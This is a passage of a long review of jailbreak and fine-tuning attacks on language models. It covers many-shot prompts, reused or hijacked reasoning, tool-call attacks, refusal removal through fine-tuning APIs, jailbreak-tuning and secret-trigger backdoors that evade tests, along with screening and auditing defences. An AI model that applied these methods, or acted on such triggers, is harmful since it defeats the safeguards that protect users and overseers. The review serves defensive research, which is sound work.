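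Some GAP cases may be less serious than they appear. The researchers scored the final reply after all tool calls had finished, and in four of the six subject areas they counted any call to a data-access tool as forbidden. A model might therefore have opened a record, recognised that it was private and declined to share it. But a refusal after the call can be too late if the tool has already changed a record or sent a file.

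Blocking forbidden tool calls at runtime reduced leaks of personal information on all six models, but did not detectably reduce how often the models attempted those calls. A developer could therefore use an external rule to limit damage even though the model continued to behave unsafely.

*Mind the GAP* does not repeat Wu and colleagues' forced-call attack, and it measures access to private information more than harmful instructions. It does show that checking whether a model refuses in text is not enough when the model can also take actions. It also cites an earlier experiment by Kumar and colleagues, in which a web-browsing agent based on GPT-4o attempted 98 of 100 harmful tasks, although the model refused the same requests in chat. People had rewritten the prompts for the agent, so browser access may not explain the whole difference.

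Researchers continue to develop jailbreaks that use function calls. *Beyond the Prompt* builds a false history of calls and error messages over several turns. *Jailbreaking Large Language Models through Iterative Tool-Disguised Attacks via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) disguises harmful requests as legitimate tool calls. According to the paper, these requests are hard to catch because models must keep legitimate tools working and have seen few training examples of harmful calls.

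### Hundreds of examples in one prompt

Long context gives an attacker another way to change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) filled a prompt with a fictional conversation in which an assistant repeatedly complied with harmful requests, then added the request they wanted answered. The basic attack requires an API that lets customers supply earlier assistant replies. ChatGPT and Claude's chat application did not allow this.

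The attack exploits in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt. Claude 2.0 gave almost no harmful answers after five examples but gave them consistently after 256. On requests about weapons, disinformation and similar subjects, the success rate was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens. A refusal classifier judged these answers, so the rates measure compliance more than usefulness.

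Around 128 examples were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B give harmful answers to a set of personality questions. All five models date from 2023, so this result does not show how many examples a current model would need.

Anil and colleagues found that the effect of additional examples followed a power law:

−E[log P(harmful answer | n examples)] = C × n^(−α) + K

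The left side is the average negative log-probability of a harmful answer, so lower values mean a more effective attack. C sets the initial difficulty, α determines how quickly adding examples strengthens the attack, and K is the value the curve approaches as n grows.

Suppose that the harmful answer to a request is a single word, C is 10, α is 0.5 and K is zero. The probability of that answer would be:

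- about 0.005% with one example
- about 0.7% with four examples
- about 8% with 16 examples
- about 54% with 256 examples.

A tester who stopped at four examples would probably see only refusals, even though the probability of a harmful answer had already risen more than a hundredfold. Anil and colleagues measured this early rise using log-probabilities. They left Google's models out of this comparison because Google did not provide the ones they needed.

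Refusal training raised C but did not reduce α. In the example, doubling C to 20 lowers the probability with 256 examples from 54% to 29%, but an attacker could restore it to 54% by using 1,024 examples. In general, if C is multiplied by m, the attacker needs m^(1/α) times as many examples to reach the same probability. A strict limit on prompt length could then stop the attack, although it would make the model less useful to people with long documents.

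The researchers next trained models to give harmless answers to prompts containing up to ten harmful examples. Supervised training, in which the model learns from written answers, and reinforcement learning again raised C but left α largely unchanged. The models became safer when prompts contained few examples but still learned harmful behaviour from longer prompts.

This weakness may be difficult to fix without harming useful abilities. Anil and colleagues found similar power laws when models learned harmless tasks from examples, which suggests that the same mechanism may support both the attack and ordinary learning. Larger versions of Claude 2.0 also learned faster from the examples, so the attack was more effective on more capable models.

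Attackers did not need examples of the exact harm they wanted. On requests involving deception, examples from a wide range of other harmful subjects worked about as well as examples of deception, though examples about discrimination alone did not. Changing the speaker labels altered C but not α, and often made the attack stronger. Attackers could therefore easily evade a filter that recognised only the standard conversation format.

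In a test with 205 harmful examples, adding warnings before and after the prompt lowered the attack success rate from 61% to 2%, while adding examples of refusals lowered it only to 54%. Anil and colleagues did not measure whether the warnings made the model less useful, and they did not report an attack adapted to them.

Anthropic's research announcement, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), reports that the company had warned other developers and added mitigations to its own systems. Anthropic's later decision to reject prefills would not by itself prevent this attack, because the prompt can end with a user message. Banning all assistant text in prompts would disrupt legitimate use, because developers need to supply the assistant's earlier replies in ordinary conversations.

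### Reusing displayed reasoning

Models that reason before answering may show users some or all of that reasoning. In *H-CoT*, Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether attackers could use it against the model. They collected reasoning a model had displayed, adapted it to a harmful request and included it in the user's message. This does not require prefilling, unlike planting text directly in the reasoning stage.

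They used 50 requests for criminal methods, presented as material for teachers or professional training. Each request went to a model five or ten times, and the success rate was the share of attempts that produced harmful help. The table below instead shows the share in which the model refused or replied harmlessly:

| Model | Plain request | With reused reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 99.2% | 5.4% |
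| o1-pro | 98.8% | 2.4% |
| o3-mini | 91.6% | 2.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.8% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 8.4% | 0.0% |

The researchers had selected requests that o1 refused, which partly explains its high score without the attack. DeepSeek and Gemini had little room to get worse. Over five plain attempts per request, each model gave at least one harmful answer to 48 of the 50 requests, so counting requests instead of attempts would already give an attack success rate of 96%.

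The attack also produced more harmful answers than two existing jailbreaks. On o1, reused reasoning succeeded in 94.6% of attempts, compared with 32.0% for the stronger of the two jailbreaks. A language model rated the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 5, with failures counted as 0, and the average was 4.30 for reused reasoning and 0.50 for the jailbreak. Dividing these averages by the success rates gives about 4.5 and 1.6 for successful answers alone, so the new attack's successful answers were also more harmful on average.

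Kuo and colleagues think o1 reasoned in two stages, first checking whether the request complied with OpenAI's policy and then working out how to answer. Supplying an altered policy judgement made the attack fail, apparently because the judgement drew attention to the rules. Text that resembled the second stage often succeeded, perhaps because the model continued solving the problem without properly checking the request. The researchers support this explanation with an argument from information theory, which they describe as an analogy, not a formal proof.

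The reasoning text may have worked simply because it looked plausible, whether or not it came from a real model. Neither comparison jailbreak used imitation reasoning written by someone who had not seen the model's own reasoning. The experiment therefore shows that the whole attack worked, but does not measure how much the displayed reasoning contributed.

The researchers tested o1 and o1-pro through the ChatGPT website in January 2025. When they tested o1 again in February, it gave harmful answers to plain requests more often. Results also varied with the apparent location of the user's internet connection. The researchers suspected that OpenAI had weakened safety to compete with DeepSeek, but their tests could not establish the cause. The attack remained highly successful across dates and locations.

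### Showing or hiding the reasoning

Kuo and colleagues recommend hiding reasoning about safety rules, because that reasoning can help attackers learn how to change a request. They report that after an update, the o3-mini website showed the word "None" instead of the reasoning for some dangerous requests. The o3-mini API showed no reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 displayed its full reasoning and sometimes a harmful answer, which it then replaced with a refusal. A user could save the answer before it disappeared.

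Hiding a model's reasoning did not prevent the attack, because an attacker could use reasoning displayed by another model. The researchers attacked o3-mini with reasoning adapted from o1, and 98.0% of attempts succeeded. In their discussion, they describe o3-mini as less affected than o1, but they report a higher success rate and harmfulness rating for o3-mini.

Hiding a model's reasoning also removes information that can help users understand how it reached its answer. Kuo and colleagues suggest separating any supplied reasoning from the underlying request and judging the request on its own, but they did not test this defence. Training models to reason better about safety is another possibility, but it would still need to work when someone has filled the prompt with misleading reasoning.

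A later attack works without displayed reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) padded harmful requests with long passages of harmless puzzle-solving. On HarmBench requests, they reported attack success rates of 99% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 94% on o4-mini, 100% on Grok 3 mini and 94% on Claude Sonnet 4. Hong and colleagues' strongest chat attack had reached 68% on Claude Sonnet 4, although they used different requests and a different judge.

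Zhao and colleagues examined models' internal activity to find out why the padding worked. They found signals in the middle layers that reflected the strength of safety checking, and signals in later layers that reflected its outcome. Long harmless reasoning weakened both and drew the model's attention away from the harmful words. Their interventions on the parts of the model that direct attention supported this explanation.

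In Struppek and colleagues' tests, GPT-OSS was easier to attack without its reasoning, so more reasoning does not always make a model less safe. Reasoning may make a model safer when it is about the harmful request and less safe when it is mostly about something else. If so, hiding the reasoning from users would deprive attackers of some information but would not fix the weakness.

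## The first fine-tuning API experiments

Most of the attacks described so far have to get past the safeguards again with every request. An attacker who uses a fine-tuning API makes a lasting change to the model itself. OpenAI began selling fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, in August 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates* describes screening customers' training data with the company's Moderation API, which classifies unsafe text, and a second system powered by GPT-4.

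Three groups of researchers soon weakened refusals this way. Their results are historical because they concern 2023 models and OpenAI's screening at the time. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests paired with harmful answers. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, trained GPT-4 on 340 such pairs. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way to train models to refuse.) Pelrine and colleagues, who attacked GPT-4's functions and document retrieval, also fine-tuned the model and found that harmless examples could be enough to weaken its refusals.

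| Researchers | Model | Training examples | Cost | Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 harmful | Under $0.20 | GPT-4, counting only its top score for harm | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| Zhan and colleagues | GPT-4 | 340 harmful | Under $245 (estimate) | One of the researchers | 6.8% | 94.9% |
| Pelrine and colleagues, plain requests | GPT-4 | 100 harmless | – | GPT-4, counting only its top score for harm | 0.0% | 37.3% |
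| Pelrine and colleagues, requests with the start of an answer added | GPT-4 | 100 harmless | – | GPT-4, counting only its top score for harm | 0.8% | 71.2% |
| Pelrine and colleagues, questions about one politician | GPT-4 | 15 biased | – | GPT-4, counting negative answers | 5% | 30% |

The $0.20 covers only OpenAI's charge for training, while the $245 also covers writing the requests, generating answers and sorting them. OpenAI did not yet sell GPT-4 fine-tuning directly, and Zhan and colleagues had access through a joint testing project with the company. They therefore estimated the price of the training, about $63, from the price for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

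The 94.9% figure represents 56 of 59 requests and includes answers that gave harmful help while discouraging the user from acting on it. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4 had answered four of the 59. Three of those four were borderline, such as a request for an article promoting gambling.

The last row of the table counts negative answers about Hillary Clinton, not refusals. Pelrine and colleagues state in their summary that 15 harmful examples can remove core safeguards from GPT-4, but those examples taught the model to speak badly of Clinton. They raised the number of negative answers to 20 questions about her from one to six, and 30 biased examples raised it to 20. The 15 examples made up less than 1% of the training set, so a company that trains a model on its users' conversations could introduce a similar bias by accident. OpenAI's screening rejected the sets of 10 and 100 openly harmful examples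 that the researchers submitted for GPT-4.

### Harmful, identity and ordinary data

Qi and colleagues compared three kinds of training data on GPT-3.5 Turbo and the open-weight Llama-2-7B-Chat. They tested each model on 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that OpenAI's or Meta's usage policies prohibited. None of the test requests appeared in the harmful training data.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama-2-7B-Chat, before | Llama-2-7B-Chat, after |
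|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| 10 identity examples | 0% | 87.3% | 0% | 68.2% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The rates before training differ because each kind of data had its own system prompt, which the researchers used before and after training.

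The identity examples contained nothing harmful and only trained the model to describe itself as an obedient assistant and carry out innocent instructions in that role. The system prompt used in the test gave the model the same role, but neither untuned model gave a harmful answer with that prompt. Longer training increased the share of requests to which GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers, from 7.3% after three passes through the ten examples to 49.1% after five and 87.3% after ten.

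Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of instructions and answers that many developers have used to make models more helpful. Qi and colleagues removed examples that appeared to deal with safety, leaving about 50,000 in Alpaca and 14,600 in Dolly, and trained models for one pass through each collection. They also trained Llama on a collection of questions about images, which raised its harmfulness rate from 0% to 18.8%. A well-meaning customer could therefore weaken a model's refusals without noticing.

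GPT-4 judged all these answers. To check its scores, four of the researchers rated 400 answers themselves, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with GPT-4's. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.79 for whether an answer was harmful, but only 0.54 for the exact score from 1 to 5. The rates in the table count only answers that scored 5, so they are less certain than the overall rise in harmful answers.

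### How a few training steps undo refusals

Fine-tuning changes the weights so that the model gives the example answers a higher probability. Let sᵢ be the system prompt in example i, uᵢ the user's message and aᵢ the desired answer. If θ stands for the original weights, training looks for the change Δθ that minimises:

loss = −Σᵢ log P(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

This formula is the same for harmful and harmless answers, so the same procedure can teach a model to write in a company's house style or to comply with harmful requests.

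The loss is high when the model assigns the desired answer a low probability, so training pushes hard against a refusal. Suppose a model starts 99% of its responses with a refusal and 1% with agreement. Models calculate probabilities from the exponentials of raw scores, so the two scores differ by only ln(99) ≈ 4.6. Five training steps that each shifted this difference by about 1.8 toward agreement would reverse the odds, and the model would then agree 99% of the time.

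Those probabilities are invented, but Qi and colleagues did need only five steps to raise Llama's rate to 50.0%. Each step used all ten harmful examples. With 100 harmful examples, training only a small set of added weights (a method called LoRA) gave a rate of 80.6%, about the same as the 80.0% from training every weight. Qi's later finding that refusal training acts mostly on the first few tokens helps explain why such a small change is enough.

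The ten examples could not have covered every subject in the test, so the models must have learned something more general than ten new answers. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a Stanford HAI policy brief about the experiments, concludes that fine-tuning broadly removes the guardrails and reveals behaviour the model was already capable of.

Zhan and colleagues found limits to this generalisation. Their test requests resembled the training requests, and when they asked the fine-tuned GPT-4 directly for information about weapons, a subject further from its training data, it tended to refuse. It gave the information only after several turns of conversation that made it more compliant. In the one case where they report the comparison, untuned GPT-4 still refused after the same conversation. Fine-tuning had therefore weakened the refusals on these subjects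 enough for a chat attack to work, but had not removed them.

### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

When every training example is an ordinary question with a helpful answer, the loss rewards helpfulness but has no term for continuing to refuse, so the weights that produce refusals can change as a side effect. Qi and colleagues suggest this may happen because the model forgets earlier training as it learns something new (catastrophic forgetting), or because being helpful and being harmless require conflicting changes to the weights.

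Pelrine and colleagues cite another explanation, by Jain and colleagues, in which fine-tuning adds a shallow "wrapper" around a model's abilities and leaves the abilities themselves mostly unchanged. On this account, training on ordinary data replaces the safety wrapper with a neutral one. The explanations are compatible, and neither group ran an experiment to distinguish between them.

If refusals fade because nothing in the fine-tuning data supports them, adding examples of refusals should help, and Qi and colleagues found that it partly did. Mixing 100 refusals with the 100 harmful examples lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%. Adding ten refusals to the identity examples lowered the rate from 87.3% to 13.0%. For Alpaca, 250 refusals lowered it from 31.8% to 21.8%, but using 1,000 gave no further improvement, with a rate of 22.1%. The model was never as safe as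 it had been before fine-tuning.

The training settings also mattered. Fine-tuning Llama on Alpaca raised the rate to 16.1% with the officially recommended settings and to 46.4% with a higher learning rate and smaller batches. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate fell with longer training, from 31.8% after one pass through Alpaca to 23.0% after five. Overfitting may have made the model less able to answer harmful requests, rather than more likely to refuse them.

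The content of harmless data can matter more than the quantity. In Pelrine and colleagues' tests on GPT-4, 1,000 Alpaca examples raised the rate of harmful answers only from 0.8% to 1.3%, even when they added the start of an answer to each request. A different set of 100 harmless examples raised it to 71.2%. The damage also varied by subject in Qi and colleagues' tests, where ordinary data weakened refusals most consistently on malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning. They suspect that the original safety training or the pretraining data covered some subjects better than others.

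### What the model still knows

Because training mainly has to change how an answer opens, a few hundred examples should leave the model's knowledge of chemistry or programming largely intact. This would explain why Zhan and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-4 performed almost as well as the original. Its score fell from 82.0% to 81.3% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and from 37% to 35% on a set of school mathematics problems.

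GPT-3.5 Turbo lost more of its general ability in Qi and colleagues' experiments. They used MT-Bench, which rates a model's answers to general questions from 1 to 10. The original model scored 8.00, compared with 7.46 after training on 100 harmful examples, 6.68 after Alpaca and 6.62 after the identity examples. The innocent-looking data therefore lowered the model's score more than the openly harmful data did. After training on harmful examples, the model did worse on several multiple-choice legal tasks but better on some that required a written answer.

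Removing a model's refusals gives the attacker access to knowledge the model already has. Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on answers from a version of Llama 2 that did not refuse requests and was weaker than GPT-4. The fine-tuned GPT-4 nevertheless produced detailed instructions for an illegal weapon modification, a task that open-source models did poorly. It must have drawn on what it had learned before fine-tuning. However, they do not report checking whether the instructions would work.

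A privacy test by Pelrine and colleagues gives weaker evidence of the same kind. They trained GPT-4 to reveal the email addresses of ten public figures, then asked it for the addresses of 20 other people, all AI researchers. Ten of its answers were correct, but eight of those were simple combinations of a name and a domain, which the model could have guessed.

The biased answers about Clinton show that fine-tuning can also teach new behaviour. In a similar test, Pelrine and colleagues trained GPT-4 to endorse conspiracy theories, then asked it open-ended questions about theories absent from the training data. The share of truthful answers fell from 100% to 6.6% when questions were worded as in training, and to 60% when they were worded differently. The attacker supplied the falsehoods, and the model learned to produce more of them. This approach is harder for someone who wants dangerous technical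 help, because writing correct training answers requires the knowledge the attacker lacks.

### How close a closed model comes to an open one

Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) published the policy brief in January 2024. It argues that a closed model with a fine-tuning API has a risk profile "much closer" to that of an open model. It therefore advises policymakers to focus on overseeing how people use models, sharing information and reducing risks, rather than on whether a model is open or closed.

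The experiments support this argument for refusal training. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples affected the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo more than the open Llama 2, and cost less than a dollar. Both models also became less safe after training on ordinary data, which is a good reason to oversee the companies that adapt models as well as the original developers. If a school buys a tutoring application, the safety tests on the original model may no longer apply to it.

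But Stanford HAI does not claim that the risks are equal, and ease of removing refusals is only one part of the risk. The provider of a fine-tuning API runs the training and keeps the finished model on its own computers, so it retains several safeguards that the developer of an open-weight model gives up on release.

A provider can screen the fine-tuning data. As far as Qi and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's screening for GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023 flagged none of their 100 harmful examples. Their own GPT-4 judge gave all 100 the highest score for harm, so better screening was possible. However, none of the tools they tried, including that judge, flagged the identity examples. More thorough screening also means inspecting customers' data, which may be private or commercially valuable.

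Providers can also improve their screening after an attack becomes known. Zhan and colleagues reported their results to OpenAI, which began to filter some harmful training prompts, though the researchers' dataset still passed. When Pelrine and colleagues tried the same dataset later, OpenAI blocked it. Developers cannot make a similar correction to model weights that people have already downloaded.

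A provider can test a fine-tuned model before letting the customer use it, but an attacker may be able to hide the change from those tests. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests only when they contained a secret phrase. The model gave harmful answers to 4.2% of requests without the phrase and 63.3% of those with it. Pelrine and colleagues produced a similar gap without planning a secret trigger. After two rounds of training on harmless data, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 3.5% of plain requests. That rose to 80.8% when they added the start of an answer to each request, so testing only plain requests would have missed most of the harmful behavior.

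Output filters can block harmful answers even when the model no longer refuses, but the tools available in 2023 offered little protection. When Qi and colleagues ran the Moderation API on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo after the ten-example attack, it flagged 10.3%, while the GPT-4 judge gave 88.8% the highest score for harm. The Moderation API mainly detected toxic or explicit language and often missed subjects such as malware and fraud. The gap was a weakness of that classifier, which a provider could replace without retraining the model.

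The provider also has a record of who paid for the training and what they asked the model afterwards. It can suspend the account, delete the fine-tuned model or stop offering fine-tuning. None of the three groups measured how quickly OpenAI would have noticed a real attacker, so their results provide little evidence of how well these measures work. An open-weight developer can put conditions in a licence. Qi and colleagues suggest requiring safety checks before anyone releases a modified version, but they acknowledge that such terms are hard to enforce.

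People can also share modified open-weight models. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* argues that cheaper fine-tuning methods and ways of dividing the cost among many people make malicious use easier and oversight harder. Once someone publishes a model with its refusals removed, others can use it without training it themselves. A customer of a fine-tuning API has no weights to publish and could only share access to an account that the provider can close.

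The comparison also depends on which models a company lets customers fine-tune. *Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) reports that in July 2025 Anthropic offered fine-tuning only for the older and smaller Claude 3 Haiku, and Google offered it for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The institute lists safety mitigations for both, although Murphy and colleagues found that Google's service did not screen training data. Meta and DeepSeek had released the weights of their most advanced models without safeguards designed to resist tampering. An attacker could therefore fine-tune those models freely, but could not fine-tune Anthropic's most capable models.

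## Fine-tuning APIs with data screening

Companies improved their data screening after the 2023 experiments. By 2025, Murphy and colleagues found that the attacks Qi, Pelrine and their colleagues had published no longer worked. Murphy's team then tried a stronger method, jailbreak-tuning, on the best models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic let customers fine-tune.

In jailbreak-tuning, the attacker trains a model on harmful requests that all contain the same added text, then includes that text in prompts to the finished model. The text may be a jailbreak, a meaningless trigger phrase or a harmless instruction about style. Murphy and colleagues tested two kinds of jailbreak. "Competing objectives" jailbreaks set the model's training to be helpful against its training to refuse. "Mismatched generalisation" jailbreaks ask for answers in a cipher or a rare language, which refusal training may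 not have covered. Enough harmful data passed screening at OpenAI and Amazon Bedrock for the attacks to work.

### Scores with and without fine-tuning

Murphy and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to score responses to 60 StrongREJECT requests from 0 to 1, and reported the average. The scores for plain requests in the first row below come from *Illusory Safety*, an earlier report by the same group (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025).

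| Attack | Models | StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests, no fine-tuning | GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.06 or less |
| Known jailbreaks, no fine-tuning | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Under 0.6 |
| Known jailbreaks, no fine-tuning | Other models in the main test | Under 0.5 |
| Fine-tuning on harmful data alone | GPT-4o | About 0.35 |
| Jailbreak-tuning with a style instruction | GPT-4o | 0.7 or more |
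| Jailbreak-tuning with competing objectives | Models in the main test | 0.8 or more |

The main test covered GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and their mini versions, Gemini 1.5 Flash and 2.0 Flash, and Claude 3 Haiku. It used each known jailbreak only once per request, although the designers of two of them recommend repeated tries. The table may therefore understate what an attacker could achieve by prompting alone.

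The researchers also ranked ten combinations of training and prompting, with 95% confidence intervals for each rank. Competing-objectives jailbreak-tuning ranked first on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, in the top two on Claude 3 Haiku and in the top three on Gemini 1.5 Flash. On every model, jailbreak-tuning was at least as effective as any other attack they tried. The comparison is incomplete for Claude because Amazon's screen rejected the training jobs that used harmful data without a jailbreak.

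Training on harmful data and adding a jailbreak afterwards gave only part of the effect, so the model had to learn the two together. A smaller experiment on GPT-4 used so little harmful data that ordinary fine-tuning barely weakened its refusals:

| Text added to the harmful data | Refusal rate | StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 0.03 |
| Trigger phrase | 67.9% | 0.22 |
| Cipher instruction | 52.9% | 0.20 |
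| Competing-objectives jailbreak | 52.1% | 0.36 |
| Style instruction | 39.2% | 0.46 |

The style instruction did best here, though it does not work as a jailbreak by itself. The cipher and the competing-objectives jailbreak had almost the same refusal rate but very different scores, probably because writing in cipher made the answers worse. Refusals score 0, so dividing each score by the share of requests answered gives the average quality of the answers, about 0.42 for the cipher and 0.75 for the jailbreak.

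Murphy and colleagues cannot fully explain why the added text matters so much. They had suggested in *Illusory Safety* that the text concentrates the training on one weak point instead of spreading it across the model's defences. However, trigger phrases did not consistently strengthen the attack on two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

On those two models, the researchers varied the amount of harmful data and the strength of the training. Ten harmful examples could remove almost all refusals. Every attack had little effect with very light training and came close to the maximum score with very heavy training. The competing-objectives jailbreaks had a clear advantage only between these extremes, so their main benefit to an attacker is that they need less data and computing power.

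Screening can still limit the damage by reducing how much harmful data an attacker can use. Google's Vertex AI had no screen to pass, so the researchers could also train Gemini on far more harmful data. The extra data raised the harmfulness of Gemini 1.5 Flash by around 50 percentage points, but that of Gemini 2.0 Flash by only 10 to 20, because the smaller amount had already caused most of the increase in that model. Murphy and colleagues conclude that a provider may need stricter screening for models that learn harmful behaviour more easily.

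### Prompt strength and fine-tuning strength

On all the models, jailbreaks that worked better before fine-tuning also tended to work better in jailbreak-tuning. The correlation remained after the researchers excluded jailbreaks that had scored zero without fine-tuning. An attacker could therefore compare jailbreaks cheaply in chat before paying for a training job. A developer could use the same method to find the most dangerous jailbreaks and train the model to resist them.

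The correlation rests on few data points, especially at the upper end, because most of the jailbreaks had little effect on the original models. It also cannot predict the results for trigger phrases and style instructions, which strengthened fine-tuning attacks on several models but were not effective jailbreaks.

### Abilities after fine-tuning

Three of the four OpenAI models scored about the same on MMLU after jailbreak-tuning, which suggests that the method need not make a model less capable. Murphy and colleagues asked each model 570 questions, ten from each of the test's 57 subjects. They left out the cipher attack because the models applied the cipher inconsistently. Jailbreak-tuned models did as well as or better than models trained on harmful data alone. With this many questions, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about three points either way, so a small loss could have gone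 unnoticed.

MMLU does not test whether harmful instructions would work, and a high StrongREJECT score can hide a loss of quality. *Illusory Safety* describes a version of R1-Distill-Llama-70B, an open-weight model related to DeepSeek-R1, that scored over 0.93 on StrongREJECT and refused only 1.7% of requests. When the researchers read its answers, they found that the model had stopped reasoning and that the answers were much worse. They chose a lower-scoring version for their main results.

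### Newer and larger models

Murphy and colleagues report that newer models were more vulnerable in several cases, most clearly Gemini 2.0 Flash compared with 1.5 Flash. The attack also worked on GPT-4.1, then OpenAI's newest fine-tunable model. Producing a version that no longer refused took ten minutes of engineering work and less than an hour in total.

This may be a side effect of better learning, since a model that learns a customer's task from fewer examples may also learn to comply with harmful requests from fewer. *GPT-4o Guardrails Gone*, an earlier account of the research, reports that larger models were more vulnerable to harmful training data in tests of 23 models from eight series. But Murphy and colleagues compared only a few generations of closed models, which also differed in size and safety training. Their results do not establish a general trend or cover the models released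 since.

### Defences that protect the first tokens

Qi and colleagues proposed limiting how much fine-tuning can change the first few tokens of a reply. Kazdan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *No, of course I can!*, tested two simpler defences based on the same idea. In one, the original model wrote the first 15 tokens and the fine-tuned model continued. In the other, the researchers started every reply to a harmful request with a refusal, as a provider with a perfect detector of such requests could do.

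These defences cut the success rates of two earlier attacks by an average of 71% and 81%. They were much less effective against a deeper attack, which still succeeded 29% to 60% of the time against the first defence and 29% to 74% against the second. The difference follows from splitting the probability of a harmful answer into two parts:

P(harm) = P(harm | refusal) × P(refusal) + P(harm | no refusal) × P(no refusal)

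Here "refusal" means that the reply opens with one. Most attacks make such openings less common. The deeper attack leaves them in place but makes a harmful answer more likely afterwards. Kazdan and colleagues measured the parts separately on Llama-3-8B by forcing the model's opening words:

| Llama-3-8B | Opens with a refusal | Harmful after a refusal | Harmful without a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
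| Before fine-tuning | 90.7% | 3.7% | 87.0% |
| After the identity attack | 17.3% | 5.0% | 87.3% |
| After the deeper attack | 85.7% | 65.0% | 87.3% |

A defence that restores the opening refusal removes most of the harm done by Qi and colleagues' identity attack but does little against the deeper attack. Forcing Llama-3-8B to begin with a refusal even raised the deeper attack's success rate from 56% to 65%. A provider therefore has to protect both the opening refusal and what the model does after it, which is a reason to doubt that Qi and colleagues' loss would be enough on its own.

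### Screening data and testing the finished model

Providers can check a fine-tuning job before and after training. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes both checks on Azure, the company's cloud service. The training job fails if the data contains violent, sexual, hateful or self-harm content above a set severity. After training, Microsoft simulates conversations with the model and blocks it if too many of its answers are harmful. Customers cannot change these thresholds. The four categories do not explicitly cover fraud or cyberattacks, which are common subjects in misuse tests.

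OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 categories, including advice on illegal acts, that OpenAI uses to test finished models. OpenAI blocks a model that fails too many tests in any category and tells the customer which categories the model failed. This helps honest customers correct their data, but it also gives attackers the same information.

Strict screening stops some attacks. *Fine-Tuning Jailbreaks under Highly Constrained Black-Box Settings* (2025) reports that OpenAI rejected an entire fine-tuning job if it flagged one example, and that its filters blocked the researchers' early attempts. But a screen that recognises openly harmful text can miss less obvious attacks. In *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026), the safety classifier LlamaGuard flagged 87 of 100 openly harmful examples but only 7 of 100 that researchers had optimised for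 their attack.

Tests of the fine-tuned model can miss jailbreak-tuning, as they could miss the secret phrases used in 2023. Murphy and colleagues found that requests without the jailbreak had little effect on a jailbreak-tuned GPT-4, because the jailbreak also acted as a trigger.

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, tried to solve this by having an AI agent investigate each fine-tuning job. The agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4, could read the training data, question the model before and after fine-tuning, and design tests based on what it found. For example, if the data suggested a trigger, the agent could include it in harmful requests. It then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

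The researchers tested the agent on eight attacks that had evaded OpenAI's existing defences and on five harmless fine-tuned models. They ran 20 audits of each, with different sets of tools:

| What the agent could use | Attacks detected with no false alarms | Attacks detected with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| A standard set of harmful requests | 0.6% | 19.4% |
| The training data | 18.1% | 23.1% |
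| The training data and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% |
| The same, with ten audits combined | 49.4% | 50.7% |
| All tools, including tests tailored to the data | 6.2% | 56.2% |

With all the tools, the agent detected every attack at least once. It worked out two ciphers from the training data and used them to get harmful answers from the models. But the false-alarm rate is uncertain because there were only 100 audits of harmless models for each set of tools, so 1% represents a single false alarm. Avoiding that one false alarm would have reduced the detection rate from 56.2% to 6.2%. Combining ten audits gave a more stable result but required more computing power.

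Even a 1% false-alarm rate could be a problem for a provider with many honest customers. If m is the share of jobs that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then:

share of flagged jobs that are attacks = d × m / [d × m + f × (1 − m)]

If ten of 10,000 jobs were attacks, the agent would flag about six of them and 100 harmless jobs at the rates above, so only about 5% of the flagged jobs would be attacks. Staff could review the flagged jobs instead of rejecting them automatically, but about four attacks would still get through.

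Egler and colleagues tried to distract the agent with misleading training data and failed, though they expect that a more sophisticated attacker might succeed. They also warn that an agent with enough tools may jailbreak a harmless model and then wrongly attribute the result to the fine-tuning.

### Filtering answers and checking customers

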